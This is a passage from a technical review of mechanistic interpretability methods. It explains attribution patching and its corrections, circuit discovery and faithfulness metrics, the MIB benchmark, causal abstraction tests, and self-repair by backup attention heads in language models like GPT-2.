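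Kramár and colleagues also found that gradient estimates can miss an important component when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. Blocking the gradient through a layer on the indirect route disrupts the cancellation, so they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

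In Kramár and colleagues' workflow, the experimenter then patches the components with the largest estimates, which exposes any that have little real effect. Important components with small estimates are harder to find, because the experimenter would not normally patch them. The experimenter therefore also patches random groups of the remaining components and uses the results to calculate, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on the effect of any component the estimates missed.

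### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight path between the old and new activations, rather than taking it at one point, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two activations. If only one component changes, this gives the exact effect, because adding up the slope times each tiny step gives the total change.

In the small network with y = min(1, a + b), removing a on prompt Q lowers the output by 0.2, although the gradient there is 0. Along the path from a = 0.8 to a = 0, with b fixed at 0.8, the gradient stays at 0 until a reaches 0.2, where a + b falls below 1. The gradient is 1 over the remaining distance of 0.2, so integrated gradients give exactly 0.2.

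The best-known use of this idea in language models is edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the importance of the connections between components, called edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching every edge, then pruned the least important ones. For an edge from component u to component v, EAP multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the score with respect to v's input.

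Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients to make EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words at the start of the network) of the clean prompt, e, with those of the corrupted prompt, e′. The gradient comes from m blended inputs:

score of edge u → v = (u′ − u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇F(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1, …, m

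Here u and u′ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, and the gradient is again with respect to v's input. They use m = 5, so the gradient calculation takes about five times as long as in EAP. Averaging also makes it possible to use measures whose gradient is zero on the clean prompt, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the patched and original output probabilities. This divergence is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so ordinary EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

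EAP-IG blends the prompts, which moves all the components together, so it estimates a different quantity from integrated gradients applied to one component. In the small network, if a and b both shrink from 0.8 to 0 at the same rate, their sum falls below 1 when each reaches 0.5, so each gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both, but removing only one has an effect of 0.2.

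To test EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues used edge scores to build circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They then corrupted every edge outside each circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In a subject-verb agreement task, circuits from plain EAP preserved none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low. EAP-IG avoided that mistake, and its circuits did at least as well as EAP's on every task. But on IOI, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

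Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG does better than EAP even though its estimates of the effects of patching are not consistently closer to the actual effects. Its scores correlated better with the actual effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but EAP ranked the full set of edges better. EAP-IG was better at picking out the top 50 or so. A good circuit is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are the right size.

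### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) changes the rules of the backward pass instead of running it several times. It replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output score among the components of each layer in turn, with rules meant to keep the total the same. Many activation functions have the form x × g(x), and RelP treats g(x) as a constant during the backward pass. It does the same with the number that each normalisation step divides the residual stream by. Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, but someone has to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

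*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. The table gives their correlations with activation patching's effects in three of the paper's eight models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| What is patched | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.471 → 0.622 |
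| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

The gains are largest where attribution patching is weakest, especially for MLP blocks. The results are much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the comparison. Correlation is also a lenient test, since doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

If we treat the ceiling in the small network as RelP treats an activation function, we overestimate the effect of removing a. On prompt Q the ceiling turns a sum of 1.6 into 1, which is the same as multiplying by 0.625. If we hold that factor constant, removing a should lower the output by 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The actual drop is 0.2, though an estimate of 0.5 is still a better sign that a matters than an estimate of 0. Any method that divides the whole output of 1 between a and b will overestimate the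 effect of removing at least one of them on Q, because their separate effects add up to only 0.4.

EAP-IG and RelP can also rank the same model's components differently. Li and Subramani found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' component scores on the same example.

### Correcting for curvature

If a straight line is a poor approximation, the natural next step is to add the curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the error of attribution patching into two parts:

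Δ − ∇F(h) · δ = ½ δᵀHδ + r

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. The term ½ δᵀHδ measures how the score curves in the direction of the patch. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the path, the remainder r is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in size, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. For small patches, the curvature term therefore makes up most of the error.

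This curvature depends on the whole path from the component to the output. A neuron's own activation function may be nearly linear at the relevant point, while an attention head several layers later responds sharply to the neuron's output. Zhang and Wang compared the two kinds of curvature for MLP neurons in three model families. Curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving the estimates uncorrected.

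They conclude that earlier fixes, such as the exact softmax step of Kramár and colleagues, are incomplete because those fixes deal only with local nonlinearity. Their own comparison on Pythia-410M supports a milder version of this conclusion. For attention heads, their reimplementation of the method of Kramár and colleagues usefully reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the full curvature correction reduced it to 1.0%. For neurons, the local fixes reduced the error only slightly, from 35.2% to 33.8%, while the full correction reduced it to 11.7%.

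The full Hessian is too large to compute when there are many components, but the correction requires only its product with δ. The procedure is as follows.

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient ∇F(h), and keep the record of how the computer calculated it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to h in a second backward pass. The result is Hδ.
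3. Add ½ δ · Hδ to the original estimate.

This takes about three times as long as attribution patching. Zhang and Wang also describe a faster version that handles all components together in two backward passes per prompt. In that version, each component's product includes terms for its interactions with the others, so it isn't strictly the curvature of an isolated patch.

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score

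R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇F(h) · δ|)

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. An R well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while an R near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, flagging every component with R above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. That makes R useful for choosing which components to check, though a high value alone is poor evidence of a bad estimate. In GPT-2 small on IOI, correcting only the components with the highest R achieved 97% of the improvement at 28% of the cost.

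In that model, head 11 of layer 4 has the seventh-largest effect when patched. Attribution patching understated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its R of 1.32 marked it as suspect, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

### Taking several smaller steps

A single correction uses only the slope and curvature at the starting point, so it can go badly wrong when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each:

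Δ ≈ Σₖ [∇F(hₖ₋₁) · δ/K + δᵀH(hₖ₋₁)δ/(2K²)], where hₖ₋₁ = h + (k − 1)δ/K

The bound on the remaining error shrinks to L‖δ‖³/(6K²), so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25 and require ten backward passes. The table compares the methods' results for the drop in attention weight when s falls from 6 to 0, and for the effect of removing a on prompt Q with b fixed.

| Estimate | Drop in attention weight | Cost of removing a on Q |
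|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.015 | 0 |
| Single-step correction | 0.059 | 0 |
| Five sub-steps | 0.488 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.498 | 0.2 |
| Actual effect | 0.498 | 0.2 |

The softmax curves smoothly, so five sub-steps recover nearly all of the drop. The output on Q has a corner at a = 0.2, and the second derivative is 0 on both sides of it, so the curvature term contributes nothing. The five sub-steps start at a = 0.8, 0.64, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.16. Only the last starts below the corner, and it contributes a gradient of 1 times a step length of 0.16. Summing ordinary gradients at the same five points would also give 0.16, since the 0.2 for integrated gradients assumes the exact integral. The error limit doesn't apply to Q because it requires curvature that changes smoothly.

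Zhang and Wang tested the correction on five model families with up to 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included IOI, factual completion, and "greater-than", in which the model should complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The next table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

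| Model and task | Attribution patching | Single-step correction | Five sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.51 | 7.75 | 6.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the correction works best on IOI, where it reduces error by 82%. On Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error, but using five sub-steps fixes this. The correction barely helps on factual completion.

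In smaller models, integrated gradients computed for one head at a time have similar accuracy and take the same amount of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head would require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one GPU.

Integrated gradients for an isolated head should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on the IOI task with Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.26% with 10 steps to 18.47% with 35. Part of the error may therefore have a source that a better treatment of curvature would not remove, such as a mismatch between what the gradients and the patches measure.

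### Learning from a few exact measurements

Patching a component shows its exact effect and therefore the error in its gradient estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang proposed using these known errors to correct the estimates for other components in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026). On a single prompt, many components have errors in the same direction, so patching a small sample can reveal their shared shift.

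The method sorts the components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches a few from each. It then adds the median error of this sample to the estimate for every unpatched component. If the sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, it would add 0.02, so the one extreme value would not distort the correction. It uses the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates.

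Zhang and colleagues used 256 exact measurements per layer to reduce the average error for neurons of Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same computing time on patching only the components with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 neurons are only 1% of a layer, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. When they instead shifted the other estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates, the result was worse than no shift in eight of nine settings.

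A second version corrects estimates of average effects across prompts. Errors on single prompts often don't cancel in an average. In the small network, the gradient estimates for removing a are 0.8 on prompt P and 0 on prompt Q. They average 0.4, while the true average is 0.5. Adding more prompts of these two kinds in equal numbers would not change the gap.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the errors of attention heads on some calibration prompts and added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models, without any patching on the new prompts. But on IOI, it increased the error by 52% in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured each head's errors on prompts where its estimates were large, and those errors may not be typical of its errors on other prompts. The calibration also takes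 so much compute that, where it helps, it saves compute overall only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### Accuracy and scope

All these corrections address the difference between an estimate and the result of the intervention it replaces. Better gradients do not show how far that result generalises. On prompt Q, for example, integrated gradients give the exact effect of removing a, which is 0.2, but no improvement to that calculation could reveal that the effect on prompt P is 0.8.

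Even a more accurate estimate has the same limitations as the experiment it approximates. Noising one input of an OR circuit has no effect, so a perfect estimate of that patch's effect is zero. Zhang and colleagues also point out that estimating each component's effect with little error doesn't guarantee that a circuit made from those components will be faithful when everything else is changed together.

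Gradient-based estimates take less compute than interventions, so researchers can examine more prompts, and Nanda recommends using them to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. But an estimate can stay accurate on new prompts even when the explanation no longer holds. Kramár and colleagues tried their methods on a pair of unrelated text passages as well as on carefully matched prompts, and found them only somewhat less effective at finding the most important components in the unrelated passages. This is evidence that gradients can guide a search on either kind of prompt, but the components it finds may differ.

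## How is a circuit tested?

Single-component scores measure how much each part of a network matters by itself. To claim that a group of parts produces a behaviour together, researchers select a small subgraph of the network's components and connections, called a circuit, and test it as a whole.

### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to build a circuit is to rank components or edges by score and keep either the top k or all those above a threshold. This takes almost no extra compute, but it ignores how the effects combine. In the small network with y = min(1, a + b), removing either component alone on prompt Q lowers the output by 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 would discard both, and the output would fall from 1 to 0.

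*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that remeasures each effect as the circuit shrinks.

1. Start with the whole network and work backwards from the output.
2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. Keep all the edges removed so far in their corrupted state.
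3. Measure how much this increases the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the pruned model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

Suppose we apply this procedure to the small network on Q, using the drop in output as the measure and a threshold of 0.3. Removing a lowers the output by 0.2, so we leave a out. Removing b as well would lower the output by another 0.8, so we keep b. If we started with b, we would leave b out and keep a. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

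For the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. But it failed at some settings, and its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts. It also needs one forward pass per candidate edge, which makes it much slower than gradient-based methods (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*).

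### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, run with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −1 with everything ablated, and 3 for the circuit. The circuit then recovers 4 of the 5 points between the two extremes, so f = 0.8. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a fully ablated model, and a value of 1 means that its average logit difference equals the full model's.

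Other studies leave out the baseline and divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which here gives 3/4, or 75%. By that measure, the 26-head IOI circuit found by Wang and colleagues recovers 87%.

### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is a test of only one of four properties that researchers want in a circuit.

- A circuit is sufficient if it can perform the task with everything else ablated. If it can't, it lacks something the task needs, or the ablation has disrupted the parts that remain.
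- A circuit is necessary if the model loses the behaviour when the circuit alone is ablated. If the behaviour survives, the rest of the model can produce it.
- A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), researchers test this by ablating the same random members of the circuit in both the circuit and the full model. If the two then behave differently, the model has relevant parts, such as backups, that the circuit omits.
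- A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing that the task doesn't need. If it is not minimal, an explanation based on it may give irrelevant components a role.

A circuit can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose the small network also has a component c that does nothing.

| Circuit on prompt Q | Output with only the circuit intact | Output with the circuit ablated | Fault |
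|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.8 | 0.8 | Not necessary, not complete |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | None |
| a, b and c | 1 | 0 | Not minimal |

The circuit containing only b has a faithfulness of 0.8, but that score doesn't show that the model can do equally well without b. The completeness test does, because ablating b lowers the circuit's output to 0 but the full model's only to 0.8. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit did better on their criteria than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, though their circuit failed the hardest tests.

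### Kill and net

In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed two measures to report alongside faithfulness. "Kill" measures necessity:

kill = (m(N) − m(N∖C)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N∖C is the full model with the circuit ablated. If ablating the circuit in the earlier example lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1.5, kill is 2.5/5 = 0.5. That circuit can do most of the task by itself, but the rest of the model makes up for half of its loss.

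A high kill score can also come from damage to parts that many tasks share. In GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP block alone disables every task that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested. "Net" therefore subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose ablating the circuit gives kill scores of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2 on three other tasks. The negative score counts as 0, so an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another. The average damage is 0.1 and the net is 0.4.

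The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but their net scores were negative in three, meaning that ablating them damaged the other tasks more than the one they were meant to explain. A positive net score is evidence of specificity only relative to the other tasks tested, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used at most four.

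### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They retested the IOI circuit with different procedures. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole attention heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, lower when they ablated every token position, and higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first.

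A circuit's score can even depend on whether its logit difference is divided by the model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Dividing first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%.

The ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, so some of this variation is not just measurement error. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One such transformer calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, but resampling replaces it with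 an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the edge out.

Conmy and colleagues compared the results of ACDC and two other methods with the zero-ablation circuit, although all three methods had searched with resampling. When the results were compared with the resampling circuit instead, all three methods had recovered it perfectly. The choice of ablation also matters for IOI. A circuit found with zero ablation has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation preserves that behavior and isolates the parts that determine which name the model outputs.

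A faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows how it was measured, and comparing percentages from different papers is usually a mistake. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so their toolkit reports several checks instead of one score.

### Why a score above 100% counts against a circuit

If the circuit in the first example had a logit difference of 5 instead of 3, its faithfulness would be 6/5, or 120%. The circuit would then favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so it must be missing something that normally weakens that preference. For example, an IOI circuit without the heads that work against the right name could easily score above 100%. Such a circuit may be useful for finding components that help with the task, but it is a poor description of how the model behaves.

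High scores can also offset low ones in an average. If a circuit recovers 160% of the logit difference on half the prompts and 40% on the other half, its average is a perfect 100%.

### Testing circuits against chance

A percentage score does not by itself set a threshold for passing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the desired properties of a circuit into statistical tests that the circuit passes or fails.

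- The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model prompt by prompt. Each should outscore the other about half the time.
- The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's. If the circuit does all the work, they should be unrelated.
- The minimality test removes each edge in turn and compares the effect with that of removing random edges which the researchers had added to the circuit, and which they assume are useless.

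The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Two of those four, the induction and docstring circuits, come from very small models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The other two, the IOI and greater-than circuits, come from GPT-2 small.

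| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are very strict. A circuit that recovered 99% of the model's score on every prompt would score below the model in every comparison and fail the equivalence test. A pass can also mislead, because it means only that the test found no significant problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real problems. The minimality failures are more informative because they show that about half the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

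All four circuits did much better in comparisons with random circuits. Ablating any of them did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. The IOI and greater-than circuits were also more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. The circuits clearly contain important parts of the model, even if they don't include exactly the right components.

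Ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit with resampling did more damage than ablating the whole model, which corresponds to a kill score above 1. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit's necessity, measured by the effect of removing it, is not enough to judge it by.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare discovery methods under the same conditions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the prompts, the corrupted version of each prompt and the scoring, and they keep one test set private. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Not every model can do every task, so the circuit part has twelve pairs of model and task.

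A method must produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The benchmark then summarises the curve of faithfulness against size in two ways.

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and overshoot earns extra credit.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and overshoot counts against the circuit.

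Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers faithfulness. This objection is fair when CMD is used to test rankings, but less convincing when it is used to test circuits, since a circuit that includes those components without the ones they counteract does not behave like the model.

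In the 2025 results, EAP-IG did best on average. Patching each edge exactly did very well on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but got 0.49 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where EAP-IG got 0.02. The benchmark also includes a network trained to use a known IOI circuit. The score for this network is the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above an edge outside the circuit, so guessing gives about 0.5. Exact patching got 0.28, and the best version of EAP-IG got 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

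Newer methods had overtaken these by late 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1-8B tasks and the second best on the other two. In September, MAttr, a method from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), reached first place on the official leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr trains one score per component or edge. At each step it picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring parts, ablates the others, and adjusts the scores to favour the right answer.

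A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average of 5.6 is possible only if many of the circuits overshoot by a large factor. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that overshoot at some sizes can offset poor faithfulness at others. They also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25 just from circuits that contain at least half the network.

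Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored MAttr's released circuits on the benchmark's public test set and compared them with circuits from their own method, JuntaLearner, which evaluates sets of components together. Their totals give an average CMD of about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. These circuits consist of whole components, while the leaderboard's 5.6 is for circuits of edges, so the figures are not directly comparable. Which method ranks higher depends on whether overshoot counts as good or bad. MAttr's circuits also recover the behaviour at smaller sizes, so overshoot does not account for all of its lead. Part of the difference comes from the training goals, because MAttr learns by ablating everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner learns by ablating the circuit itself, as the kill test does.

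### Testing what a component represents

A circuit can pass all these tests without anyone knowing what its components represent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about what components represent. A hypothesis specifies which properties of the input each component responds to. The experimenter replaces each component's activation with its activation on a random input that shares those properties. If the hypothesis is right, the replacement should make no difference.

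For example, Wang and colleagues used patching to replace the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small with their outputs from sentences with unrelated names in the same order. This lowered the logit difference, which counts against the hypothesis that the heads respond only to whether the repeated name came first or second. Full causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network at once, treating every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the method impractical.

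An interchange intervention compares the network with an algorithm that it might be using. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding 17 and 25 by carrying a one. Replacing the carry with 0, its value in 30 + 47, changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. In the network, the experimenter replaces the part of an activation that supposedly represents the carry with its value from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of input pairs on which they agree.

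For the carry, distributed alignment search scored 65% at its best layer in Llama-3.1-8B and 35% in Gemma-2-2B. For the hypothesis that the models first compute the position of the right answer in an easy ARC question, it scored 84% and 88%. The evidence for the carry is much weaker, although a low score may also mean that the search failed to find the right features. Mueller and colleagues use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so even a perfect score wouldn't explain the model's mistakes.

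An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if corresponding interventions on the two always have corresponding results. Geiger and colleagues describe this as having the same counterfactual behaviour. This is much stricter than requiring the same answers, since two different algorithms for addition give the same answers until somebody changes an intermediate step.

The main objection is that the result depends on how freely the experimenter may match activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can compute the algorithm itself and then choose whichever activation gives the required output. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings, but they assume that the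 network represents the algorithm's variables linearly. The paper finds no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow for the sake of closer agreement between network and algorithm.

Even with a simple mapping, a trained direction can produce the predicted output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, as the network with the dormant hidden unit showed. Bayat Makou and colleagues also point to work on toy models in which several circuits and several mappings all met the usual criteria. High interchange accuracy is good evidence for an algorithm when the mapping is simple and the test pairs are new, but it does not rule out other algorithms.

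### What an average can hide

Nearly all these tests produce an average or a proportion over a set of prompts. Even the equivalence test, which compares scores prompt by prompt, reports only how often the circuit scores higher. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness varied greatly between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so they are weak evidence about the circuit. The spread of the middle half is a more serious problem, because it means the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

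A circuit can also fail completely on a rare kind of prompt. Suppose that 98 of 100 prompts for the small network are like P, where a is 0.8 and b is 0, and that on the other two a is 0 and b is 0.8. A circuit containing only a contributes nothing on those two prompts, but it still has a faithfulness of 98% and a kill score of 0.98.

Researchers can find such failures only by looking at the scores for individual prompts or searching for ablations that break the circuit. They need a proof to rule failures out for a whole region of inputs.

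## Why do the effects of single components not add up?

Researchers usually rank components by changing one at a time. But changing several together often has a very different effect from the sum of the separate changes, because each component's effect depends on what the others are doing.

### Two rock throwers

Philosophers of causation discuss a similar problem called preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before a backup cause can. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw clearly broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later if she had not thrown.

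If both rocks hit at the same moment, the result is overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that removing one cause at a time is misleading for both preemption and overdetermination. Preemption is easier to investigate because once researchers know the main cause, they can remove it and see what takes over, whereas with overdetermination they don't know where to start. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, but other researchers had already documented preemption.

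Joseph Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause, which *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts, deals with preemption by holding some facts fixed. A set of variables X is a cause of an outcome if

1. X had the values in question and the outcome occurred,
2. a change to X would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables held at the values they actually had, and
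3. no smaller part of X would have been enough.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws. If both rocks had hit the bottle at the same time, the two throws together would have been the cause. Similarly, in the small network with y = min(1, a + b), the two components together caused the output on prompt Q to be above 0.7, but neither did so alone.

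### Backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues came across preemption while checking their IOI circuit. To see whether they had missed any copies of the three Name Mover heads, they ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching in the ablated model, they found other heads that were now copying the right name. They called the eight with the largest direct effects Backup Name Mover heads. Only four of the eight had closely resembled Name Mover heads before the ablation.

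Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how these heads take over. Ablating the three Name Mover heads lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether the backups' response was protecting the behaviour, they ablated the Name Mover heads again and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, making the total drop about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond. Ablating the Name Mover heads and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

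### How large and how reliable is self-repair?

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to compensate for an ablated one. McGrath and colleagues studied it by ablating whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced a layer's output with its outputs on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers on the top token's logit changed.

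In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while the others barely changed. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top token's logit, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to keep backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

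Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, which is a better guide to how common self-repair is. They define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of their models showed partial repair on average. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the right token's logit even rose after they ablated a head that had been promoting it.

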